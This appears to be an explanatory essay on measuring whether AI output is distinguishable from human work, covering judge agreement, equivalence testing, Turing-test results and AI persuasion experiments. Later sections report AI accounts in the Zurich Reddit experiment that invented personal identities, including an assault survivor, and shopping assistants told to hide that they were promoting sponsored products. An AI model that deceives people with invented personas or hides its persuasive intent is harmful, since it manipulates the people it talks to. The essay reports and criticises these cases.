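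Neither kappa nor alpha measures accuracy. If both judges reversed every answer, the two statistics would stay the same, but a judge who had been right 80% of the time would now be right 20% of the time.

Agreement is still related to accuracy, and an evaluator can use this to find shared mistakes. Suppose half the items are AI work, the judges favor neither answer, and their errors are independent. Kappa then equals the square of their advantage. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time have an advantage of 80 points, so kappa should be 0.64. If it is much higher, the judges are reacting to the same features of the items, whether or not those features reveal the author.

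Jakesch and colleagues found a multi-judge kappa of 0.07. Judges who were right 63% of the time and otherwise judged independently would agree that much. The study's participants were right less than 52% of the time, which alone would give a kappa of about 0.001, so they must have agreed for reasons that misled them about as often as they helped. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) describes this under the heading "Low Accuracy, High Agreement", but "high" is too strong. A kappa of 0.07 means that two participants agreed on about 53.5% of profiles, compared with 50% by chance.

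Even this weak agreement makes a crowd's majority vote much less accurate. It implies that the share of readers who suspect a profile varies between profiles with a standard deviation of √(0.07 × 0.25), or about 13 points. A majority of 1,001 independent judges with 51.7% accuracy would be right 86% of the time. If their accuracy varied between profiles along a bell curve with that standard deviation, the majority would be right only about 55% of the time.

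### Noise, skill and standards

Judges can disagree because someone is tired or clicks the wrong button, because some are better at the task, or because they have different ideas of what they should be judging. Collecting more answers averages out random mistakes. The evaluator should report differences in skill as a finding. Clearer instructions can settle some differences in standards, but not differences in taste.

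Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, statistically separate these causes from one another and from the difficulty of the items, which makes even equally able judges disagree. They applied their method to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and explanations without knowing whose they were. Differences between items explained most of the departures from the consensus answer, followed by differences between people and then differences between the two rounds.

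Giving a judge the same items twice reveals random error. If a judge slips at random on 10% of answers, the two sets of answers will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The gap between passes has to be long enough for the judge to forget the items. Asking the same person again can also improve accuracy, as *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* found for people deciding whether two photographs show the same face.

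An evaluator can look for lasting differences in skill with *split-half reliability*, which means scoring each judge separately on two halves of the items and checking whether judges who do well on one half also do well on the other. If the correlation between the halves is r, the reliability of the full test is 2r / (1 + r). This is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between judges.

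Scores on the video test by Xue and colleagues had a standard deviation of 14 points, and luck alone would have produced one of 11.4, so the test's reliability was only about one third, or (14² − 11.4²) / 14². To reach a reliability of 0.8, each viewer would have to judge about 140 clips instead of 18. A retest can also measure reliability. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, gave 100 of their participants the same 75 pairs of faces a week later to check that the good judges stayed good.

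Written reasons help an evaluator see when judges are applying different standards. If an AI has polished a person's essay, one careful judge may call it AI and another may call it human. In about 4% of the r/RealOrAI comments that gave reasons, the commenter argued that an item was fake but made by a person, for example with Photoshop. A form that offers only "real" and "AI" would force those people to give an answer they don't believe. An evaluator who finds such reasons in a pilot can define the categories better before the main test.

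If a judge rejects their own earlier reason when shown it again without being told whose it is, the first answer was probably a slip. If the judge still stands by it and others reject it, the judges may have different standards. An evaluator can't assume that everyone in the minority was careless. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between AI answers. In that analysis, people disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain error.

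If either a person or an AI wrote all of a text and two judges disagree about which, one of them is wrong, and a vote may help find the truth. But there may be no single right answer to which of two stories is better, and a majority vote would hide the minority's taste. In that case the evaluator should report how many people preferred each story, and who they were.

### Choosing the jury before the vote

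*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the choice of judges explicit. Developers of software that flags abusive comments usually ask several people to label each comment and keep the majority's answer, so the views of smaller groups disappear. With jury learning, the developer decides which kinds of people sit on the jury and in what proportion. A model trained on each person's past labels predicts how that person would vote on a new comment. The system then draws many juries with the chosen make-up and combines their predicted verdicts.

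Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. Compared with a standard dataset, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed 14% of the verdicts.

The jury is the reference judge for a claim about AI output, and its make-up can decide the result. In Conjointly's poll on AI images, adults under 30 had an advantage of 12 points and those over 64 had one of −8. A jury drawn half from each group would have averaged 2 points, which describes neither group. The evaluator should publish each group's result as well as the total.

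Judges with similar backgrounds may agree with one another without representing other people. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) had five Chinese-speaking language researchers pick the human answer from pairs of answers to online questions. Two scored 99% and three scored 100%. All five were native speakers who worked with language models, so their agreement is weak evidence of how much other readers of Chinese would differ.

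Later researchers have tried to model individual judges in more detail. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats each person's labels and explanations as a pattern that a language model can learn to reproduce. Simulated jurors are cheap, but they are a weak basis for claims about a new AI system. A simulation of reader 3 trained on the first three batches of articles would have predicted that reader 3 would catch o1-pro, but the real reader failed to do so.

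### Finding the best judge without being fooled by luck

The top scorer in a large group has probably also been lucky, and we can estimate how lucky from the test's reliability. With a reliability of one third, the best estimate of a person's true accuracy is the group's average plus one third of the difference between the person's score and that average. We would therefore expect someone who got all 18 of Xue's clips right to score about 75% on new clips (62.5 + 37.5/3).

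The same caution applies to reports of hidden talent. BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* reports that super-recognisers averaged 57.3% in a test of AI faces and ordinary participants 50.7%, but some ordinary participants beat the super-recognisers. The article raises the possibility that these high scorers have a special skill for spotting AI faces. They may, but the averages are so close that luck would also put some ordinary participants above many super-recognisers.

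Top scorers therefore need a second round on new items. In the first batch that Russell and colleagues tested, written by GPT-4o, reader 2 had the highest advantage of the five readers, at 97 points, and reader 3 had the lowest, at 80. In the second batch, written by Claude, reader 2 had the lowest, at 50 points, and reader 3 was perfect. Reader 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that AI overuses, which differ between models. An evaluator should therefore select judges using output from the system that the claim is about, and report how many people took part in the selection.

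If a panel will vote, it may not be worth trying to identify its best members. *The hybrid confirmation tree* notes that a simple majority is surprisingly hard to beat, even with methods that give more weight to people who did well before. An evaluator who can afford one improvement would probably gain more by adding a competent judge who looks for different signs than by ranking the current judges.

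## Turning verdicts into a claim of indistinguishability

Judges' verdicts can be "not significantly different from chance" just because the researchers collected too few of them. Many studies still conclude from this result that people can't tell AI output from human work.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A significance test starts by assuming that the judges are guessing. It then gives the probability, called the p-value, of a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed. If the p-value is below 5%, researchers conventionally conclude that the judges were not just guessing. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that if the p-value is higher, the only formally correct conclusion is that the result would not be surprising if the judges were guessing. The same result might also be unsurprising if the judges were fairly good at telling AI output from human work.

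In the experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, friends picked the real person over the AI in 13 of 20 games. A significant result would have required at least 15. If friends really are right 65% of the time, about three in four experiments of this size would fall short of 15 and report no significant difference.

Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. A well-known formulation of the Turing test has the same weakness. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) quotes the philosopher James Moor, who asked in 1976 whether an interrogator's chance of identifying the machine is "significantly greater than 50 percent". If a machine passes whenever the answer is no, a developer can make passing easier by running fewer games.

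The verdict can also depend on a single answer. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that imitates students learning to program. In a test, 71 people watched replays of code being written, some by real students and some by the AI. They identified the source correctly 450 times out of 852 (52.8%), with a p-value of 5.3%. One more correct answer would have brought the p-value below 5%.

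Very large studies have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, notes that with more than 11,000 trials even a trivial effect is statistically significant. With that many forced-choice verdicts, judges who were right 51% of the time would be significantly better than chance, though hardly anyone would care about the difference.

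### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test makes the claimant show that any difference is small. The evaluator fixes a margin, computes a 90% interval for the result, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

The margin comes first because it defines "small". The method comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one, and regulators often set the limits. Nobody sets them for AI detection, so the evaluator has to derive the margin from the intended use, as *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) recommends for simulations of human behaviour. A margin of 10 points around 50% allows judges to be right up to 60% of the time. That may be acceptable for a claim about people who decide alone, but if 101 such judges voted independently, their majority would be right about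 98% of the time, so a website that pools its users' reports needs a much narrower margin. The units also matter, because 10 points of accuracy in a forced choice equal 20 points of advantage.

The interval shows which true rates are compatible with the data. For a share p of n independent verdicts, it is approximately

p ± 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

In the Turing tests by Jones and Bergen, undergraduate judges picked LLaMA-3.1 with the persona prompt as the human in 49 of 108 games, or 45.4%. The standard error is 4.8 points, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 37.5% to 53.3%. To show indistinguishability within a 10-point margin, the whole interval would have to lie between 40% and 60%, but its lower end is below 40%. The undergraduates may have been guessing, or they may have picked the right witness more than 60% of the time. Lakens calls such a result undetermined.

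The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of error. If the true rate is outside the margin, the evaluator will wrongly claim equivalence at most 5% of the time.

The same calculation for every model that used the persona prompt gives:

| AI witness and judges | Games won | Win rate | 90% interval | Smallest margin that contains it |
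|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, undergraduates, 5 minutes | 49 of 108 | 45.4% | 37.5% to 53.3% | 12.5 points |
| LLaMA-3.1, online, 5 minutes | 90 of 139 | 64.7% | 58.1% to 71.4% | 21.4 points |
| LLaMA-3.1, online, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 55.6% | 49.0% to 62.3% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5, online, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 59.3% | 52.7% to 65.9% | 15.9 points |
| GPT-4.5, undergraduates, 5 minutes | 74 of 107 | 69.2% | 61.8% to 76.5% | 26.5 points |
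| GPT-4.5, online, 5 minutes | 111 of 147 | 75.5% | 69.7% to 81.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the six results establishes equivalence with a 10-point margin. Jones and Bergen did make their own test harder to pass by halving the p-values, which made a difference from chance easier to detect. This lowered LLaMA's p-value with the undergraduates from 17% to 8%. That is still above 5%, but it doesn't rule out a difference that matters.

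The last column helps readers who have their own idea of what counts as small. But a claimant who picks a margin of 13 points after seeing that 12.5 would be enough has not tested anything. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins derived from the data as "exclusion bounds", meaning they rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence.

Some studies do pass an equivalence test. For *WitnessGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents confirm software bugs, researchers had an AI plant bugs in real programs and checked whether they looked like bugs from the programs' own history. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each judged 700 pairs of code changes twice, once in each order, and picked the more realistic change. The researchers set the equivalence margin at 45% to 55% accuracy. GPT was right 51.6% of the time (49.1% to 54.2%) and Claude 52.1% (49.6%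 to 54.6%). Both intervals fall within the margin, so both results count as equivalent to chance.

When Claude judged one change at a time, the interval for its accuracy ran from 50.5% to 53.7%. It probably did slightly better than guessing, but the difference was within the margin. A result can therefore differ from chance and still count as equivalent to it, if the difference is too small to matter for the purpose.

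### Judges who are wrong more often than right

Online participants picked LLaMA over a real person as the human in 64.7% of the five-minute games, and the whole confidence interval lies above 50%. If they had been guessing at random, a result that far from 50% would have occurred less than once in a thousand experiments. They were responding to a real difference between the witnesses, but they mistook it for a sign that LLaMA was the human. LLaMA was more convincing than the human witnesses, so it was not indistinguishable from them.

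Jones and Bergen point out that such results may change quickly as people's expectations of machines change. Judges who misread a real difference could start answering correctly after one good explanation, whereas judges with no difference to find will stay at 50% however much they learn. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a win rate of 65% as a safer pass than one of 50%.

Whether a high win rate counts as success depends on the claim. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tests whether language models can replace the people who label data. In its simulations, models that were better than the human labellers passed 98.4% of the time under a one-sided rule and 3% under an equivalence rule. A claim of indistinguishability should be rejected if the AI seems more human than people do, even though rejecting a better labeller seems unreasonable.

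A warning about fraud needs only the one-sided rule, called a non-inferiority test. The evaluator checks that the lower end of the interval is above, say, 40%, which means that judges were right less than 60% of the time. Every result in the table passes this test except LLaMA's games with undergraduates, so five of the six pass. The evidence that online participants can be fooled is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they see no difference.

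### The Finnish Turing test

An average close to 50% can also come from judges who misread some clues and read others correctly. This probably happened in the experiment in *Cultural Competence in Context*. Each of the 36 participants in Finland asked another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 written questions, and after each pair of answers said which came from the human. The researchers told the model how long the human's answer was, so length was not a clue.

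In 23 of the 178 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. The model wrote it convincingly, so they were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Judges did somewhat better than chance when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or on what they knew about the weaknesses of language models. Overall, they were right 66 times and wrong 70 times, which looks like guessing.

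Results from different groups of judges can cancel out in the same way. If Jones and Bergen had pooled three undergraduates for every online participant, LLaMA's win rate would have been about 50%, although the online participants were clearly misjudging it. A claim that covers several groups therefore needs an equivalence test in each one.

In their final verdicts, 17 of the Finnish judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had decided before the experiment that the model would pass if this result did not differ significantly from chance, so they declared a pass. They had expected the model to fail, so there is no reason to suspect they chose a lenient test on purpose.

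But 36 games are too few to support the claim. The share of right verdicts exceeded the share of wrong ones by 3 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about −25 to +30. That interval is compatible with judges being right 65% of the time, in which case a study of this size would still find no significant difference about half the time. The Finnish judges were probably not very good at spotting the model, but the study could not establish whether they were slightly better than chance, slightly worse or just guessing.

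### How many verdicts a claim needs

To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true rate is exactly 50%, an evaluator needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / margin²

independent forced-choice verdicts. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false claim, and the 1.282 from the 20% risk of missing a true one, split between the two ends of the margin. For a 10-point margin the formula gives about 214 verdicts, six times as many as in Finland. For a 5-point margin it gives about 856, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. A non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin needs only about 155.

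Single-item tests need about the same total number of verdicts for the same margin in accuracy. A 10-point margin on the advantage equals a 5-point margin in accuracy, and testing for it takes about 428 verdicts each on AI and human items if both rates are near 50%.

These figures assume the easiest case, in which judges are right exactly half the time. If their true accuracy is 52%, 856 verdicts give only a 54% chance of establishing equivalence with a 5-point margin, and an 80% chance requires about 1,700. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 12 runs of each method are enough if the two methods are exactly equal, but about 42 are needed if they differ by just over half the margin.

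The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, and several verdicts from one judge usually are not. If one judge is good and another is bad, the second judge's tenth wrong answer tells us little that the first nine didn't. When each judge gives m verdicts and the correctness of any two of them has a correlation of ρ, the evaluator has to multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 20 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.

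| Margin | Independent verdicts | Verdicts needed at 20 per judge, correlation 0.1 | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 214 | about 620 | 32 |
| 5 points | 856 | about 2,480 | 125 |
| 3 points | about 2,380 | about 6,900 | 345 |

Each additional verdict from the same judge adds less information. If a judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, that judge can never contribute more than the equivalent of 10 independent verdicts, even by judging thousands of items, so money is better spent on recruiting more judges.

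A correlation of 0.1 means that judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is a lot. In the video test by Xue and colleagues, it was about 8 points, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.03 and a multiplier of 1.5. But even a small correlation can change a conclusion. Wang and colleagues measured a sensitivity (d′) of 0.15 and claimed equivalence within a margin of 0.3 (p = 0.038). Their calculation treated all 852 verdicts as independent, but each of the 71 judges gave 12. A correlation of 0.02 would raise the p-value above 0.05. The margin is also generous, since a d′ of 0.3 corresponds to an advantage of about 12 points.

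This problem is minor in Jones and Bergen's games because each interrogator met each persona-prompted model about once. The Finnish researchers handled it by giving each judge a single score for all the intermediate rounds. Readers often can't make the correction themselves, because most of the studies Ramos reviewed reported only overall accuracy, not individual judges' results.

### Items vary too

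A claim about a system's output has to hold for output that the judges didn't see. Some AI paintings are easy to spot and some human paintings look artificial, so the result of a test with six pairs depends heavily on which six the researchers picked. Suppose accuracy varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 13 points. With six pairs, that variation alone gives the average a standard error of 13/√6, or about 5 points, and a 90% interval that extends roughly 9 points on either side. Adding judges doesn't reduce this error. To have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence with a 5-point margin, the evaluator would need at least 58 pairs even with an unlimited number of judges.

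When many judges see the same items, the interval has to allow for variation among judges and among items. A statistical model can do this with a separate term for each judge and each item. So can the bootstrap, in which a computer draws new samples from the data thousands of times and recomputes the result. It has to draw whole judges and whole items, because drawing single verdicts would treat them as independent. *WitnessGym* kept together all verdicts on the same code change, and all changes from the same original bug.

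A claim that no one can tell AI output from human work also needs an equivalence test for each of the best judges, based on their results from a retest with new items. With a 10-point margin, each would need to judge about 214 pairs.

### Checking that the judges were trying

Judges who click at random will be right about 50% of the time, so a large sample of them will pass an equivalence test. The evaluator therefore has to show that the same judges, under the same conditions, can detect a difference when there is one.

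Jones and Bergen included the chatbot ELIZA for this purpose. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in 82% of games with undergraduates, 73% with online participants and 83% in the 15-minute replication. These results show that the interrogators weren't only guessing, and they limit how many of the verdicts could have been guesses. Someone who guesses is wrong half the time, so the share of guesses can't be more than twice the error rate. For the online participants in the five-minute games, that limit is 55%.

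This matters because guesses hide skill. If a share g of the verdicts are guesses, then

measured advantage = (1 − g) × advantage of the judges who tried.

In the worst case for that group, a measured advantage of 10 points would mean an advantage of 22 points among interrogators who were trying. The true share of guesses was probably lower, because some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA, such as its rudeness.

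ELIZA is also a crude check, because judges who can recognise a program from the 1960s may still miss a subtle difference. The evaluator should add a harder control, such as Jones and Bergen's bare-prompt models. The undergraduates identified those models far more often than the online participants did, so a result near 50% from undergraduates is better evidence that there is little difference to find.

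For text, images and code, the evaluator can alter some of the AI items to make them easier to detect. *WitnessGym* added unnecessary code or unnatural comments to 100 of its planted bugs and required each judge to pick the real bug at least 80% of the time, with a 95% interval wholly above 50%. GPT scored 92% and Claude 84.5%. By the same standard, Jones and Bergen's undergraduates would have passed the ELIZA check, and the online participants in the five-minute games would have failed it. The 80% threshold is a judgement call, but setting it in advance stops an evaluator from deciding afterwards that a weak result was good enough.

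### Rewriting a press claim

In UC San Diego's news story about these experiments, Jones says that "It's relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". The sentence doesn't identify the judges, the length of the conversation or the people the models were up against. Here is a complete statement for one of the models:

In 15-minute typed chats, paid online participants who knew that one of their two partners was a machine picked GPT-5 as the human, over another participant, in 89 of 150 games (59.3%, 90% interval 52.7% to 65.9%). GPT-5 used a persona that the researchers chose after a pilot. Participants picked the human over ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in 83% of games. The result suggests that these judges found GPT-5 more convincing than the human participants. It does not show that they found the two indistinguishable, because the interval extends past 60%, the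 upper limit of a 10-point margin around 50% that was chosen after the experiment.

A newspaper would want something shorter, such as "In 15-minute chats, online participants picked GPT-5 as the human more often than they picked the real person." This is still both more accurate and more alarming than "indistinguishable".

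## Choosing the judge for persuasion

For a claim about persuasion, the reference judge is the person the chatbot tries to persuade, and the measure is how much that person's beliefs or behaviour change. The person does not have to guess who wrote the messages. For example, a charity that uses a chatbot to raise money needs donors to give, and it may not matter whether they think they are writing to a person.

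To measure the change, researchers ask people for their views, assign them at random to a persuader or to a control conversation on a neutral topic, and ask again:

persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement after the control conversation.

A claim that an AI persuades as well as people do means that the AI's effect differs from the human effect by less than a margin set in advance.

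An AI can become harder to detect and less persuasive at the same time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made some AI persuaders write short messages at human speed. People rated these AIs 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale, but the AIs' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points.

The evaluator still has to choose whose minds count, how much attention those people pay, and which human persuaders the AI competes with.

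### Which human persuaders

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants debate either GPT-4 or another person online. Some opponents could see basic demographic facts about the participant. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of higher agreement after the debate by 81.2%, compared with human opponents. They also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties, which is the same result in another form (1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%).

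In the preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), when neither side had personal facts about its opponent, GPT-4's odds of persuading were only 21.3% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily have been chance. People did no better when they had the facts, but they were ordinary participants with little reason to try hard.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for right answers to ten two-option questions. For each question, a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, argued for the right or the wrong answer, which the researchers assigned at random. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

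Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9%. Someone who ignored the persuader would still have agreed with them about half the time, so Claude's gain was about 17.5 points and the humans' was about 10. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers were 55% accurate, compared with 62% when humans did and 70% for people who took the quiz alone.

Claude's lead fell from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. It shrank mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers, and people who had seen through one such attempt followed Claude less afterwards. A one-question test would have overstated how well Claude persuades people who interact with it repeatedly.

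Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited much stronger opponents. The debaters included four world champions, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a chat, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
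|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online participants | £12 an hour, £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, bonuses, prizes of up to £1,000, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, a week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, bonuses, prizes, about 8 hours' paid research, choice of issues | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
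| 43 of these debaters after coaching | The same, plus 8 hours with a tool for studying and practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI won in every row, but its lead over random participants was twice its lead over coached debaters. A company that reports only the comparison with random participants is giving an accurate result against a weak opponent. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

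Much of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. The coached debaters tied an AI limited to human length and speed, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). That result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of two points.

The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI text out of the human messages, but a campaign office that could paste in prepared answers might lose by less. Canvassers also usually work face to face, and part of their skill is getting a stranger to stop and listen, which the experiment did for them. None of the persuaders knew the people they were trying to persuade, and a friend or a family doctor might do better than a world champion.

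Averages across studies hide these differences. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to context, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model is in a live conversation.

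### What counts as being persuaded

A person's opinions and actions can change independently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

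Of the eight strategies, filling the conversation with information about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signing least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Across the eight, the effects on attitudes and signing had a correlation of 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so attitudes may still predict behaviour to some extent. But an evaluator who cares about behaviour has no good reason to rely on attitudes when they can measure behaviour directly.

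Attitudes moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, and signing rose mostly among those who did. A campaign should therefore test on the people it wants to influence, whether it aims to win over opponents or get supporters to turn out.

The evidence on donations comes from an experiment in which the canvassers raised funds for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. This is real behaviour, though giving away part of a bonus just received from a researcher is easier than committing to a monthly direct debit.

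Most of the effect on attitudes fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 of them rated the issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, a value indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A claim about persuasion should therefore state when the researchers measured the effect.

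People's answers can show that an AI has persuaded them, but the same people may be poor judges of whether it told the truth. In the same experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%, more than personalisation or larger models did, but where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. To find out whether a persuasive chatbot is safe to use, an evaluator needs fact-checkers as well as people to persuade.

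### A percentile against Reddit users

r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". OpenAI used posts from this forum to test o1, one of its older models. Human raters compared the model's replies with replies that Reddit users had written, and OpenAI put the model at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. It reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th.

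This percentile is the probability that raters find a random AI reply more persuasive than a random human one. The Ars Technica headline *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* presents this comparison of replies as a comparison of people. Someone who posts a hundred careless replies counts a hundred times when replies are compared, but only once when people are.

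The score also depends heavily on how many of the human replies are weak. Suppose that 80% of them are hasty and the AI always beats those, but that it beats only one in ten of the good ones. Its score is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 10% = 82%,

although it loses to a good reply nine times in ten. If the evaluator ranked it only against replies that had earned a delta, it would look much worse.

The raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, but they were not the people who had posted the opinion. A rater with no stake in the question may admire an argument that would annoy the person it is aimed at. These ratings can help a developer compare two versions of a model, but they don't show how many people either version would persuade.

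### The Zurich experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on the people who held the opinions. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports on 1,061 posts, which they randomly assigned to three kinds of reply. One used only the post. Another also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

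| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal data | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The Zurich team also ranked the AI against individual users by the share of comments that earned deltas. With personal data, the AI ranked in the 99th percentile of all users and the 98th of experienced users. This percentile is based on minds changed per comment, so it isn't comparable to OpenAI's.

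The right person awards the delta, since it is their view at stake. But these people had asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters do, and the abstract reports no later check on whether the change lasted. The researchers dropped posts that had since disappeared, leaving 478 of 1,061. Even if none of the dropped posts had produced a delta, and each group had lost the same share, the rate for the AI with personal data would have been about 8%, still about three times the human rate.

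A larger problem is that the AI had advantages over honest human commenters. For each post, models wrote 16 drafts and another model chose one, while human users usually post whatever they have written. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of them. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* lists a male survivor of sexual assault among the personas. The 18% is therefore the success rate of selected replies from an author who, unlike honest commenters, was free to invent a life story.

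The abstract also says that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. As in other cases where readers weren't asked about authorship, some may have suspected AI without saying so.

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and told the forum on 26 April. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Nobody had agreed to take part or to have a model guess their ethnicity, and people had answered invented accounts of trauma as if they were real. iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias write in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that the experiment was unquestionably unethical.

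The researchers apologised but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The Washington Post (2025) reports that their university's ethics committee had reviewed a project of four studies, including this experiment, on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee's assessments were only recommendations, and that it planned to review studies more strictly and contact online communities beforehand.

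Realistic conditions are valuable, but that doesn't justify this design. The researchers could have asked the moderators first and tested the AI without false identities. The moderators accepted OpenAI's use of an offline archive, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. An archive can't show whether a poster would have changed their mind, so studies that use one answer a narrower question.

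Other researchers have found compromises. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes Reddit bots whose profiles identified them as research bots, and acknowledges that some users probably never looked. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants consented to a study in which information might be inaccurate, and those who heard arguments for a conspiracy received corrections before leaving. An evaluator can also recruit people who agree to encounter persuasion at some unspecified time over several weeks. They will be a little more alert than the public, but that is an acceptable drawback.

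### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Evidence suggests that labeling an argument as machine-written often doesn't protect people from being persuaded by it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind because they assumed its position was fixed.

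Exercise times are an uncontroversial subject, and people may react differently when an AI criticises their party. Knowing that a chatbot has a slant may also affect people more than knowing that it is a chatbot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports on AI shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the assistant would promote some products, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. When the researchers told the AI to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, presumably because it had to promote the products less openly.

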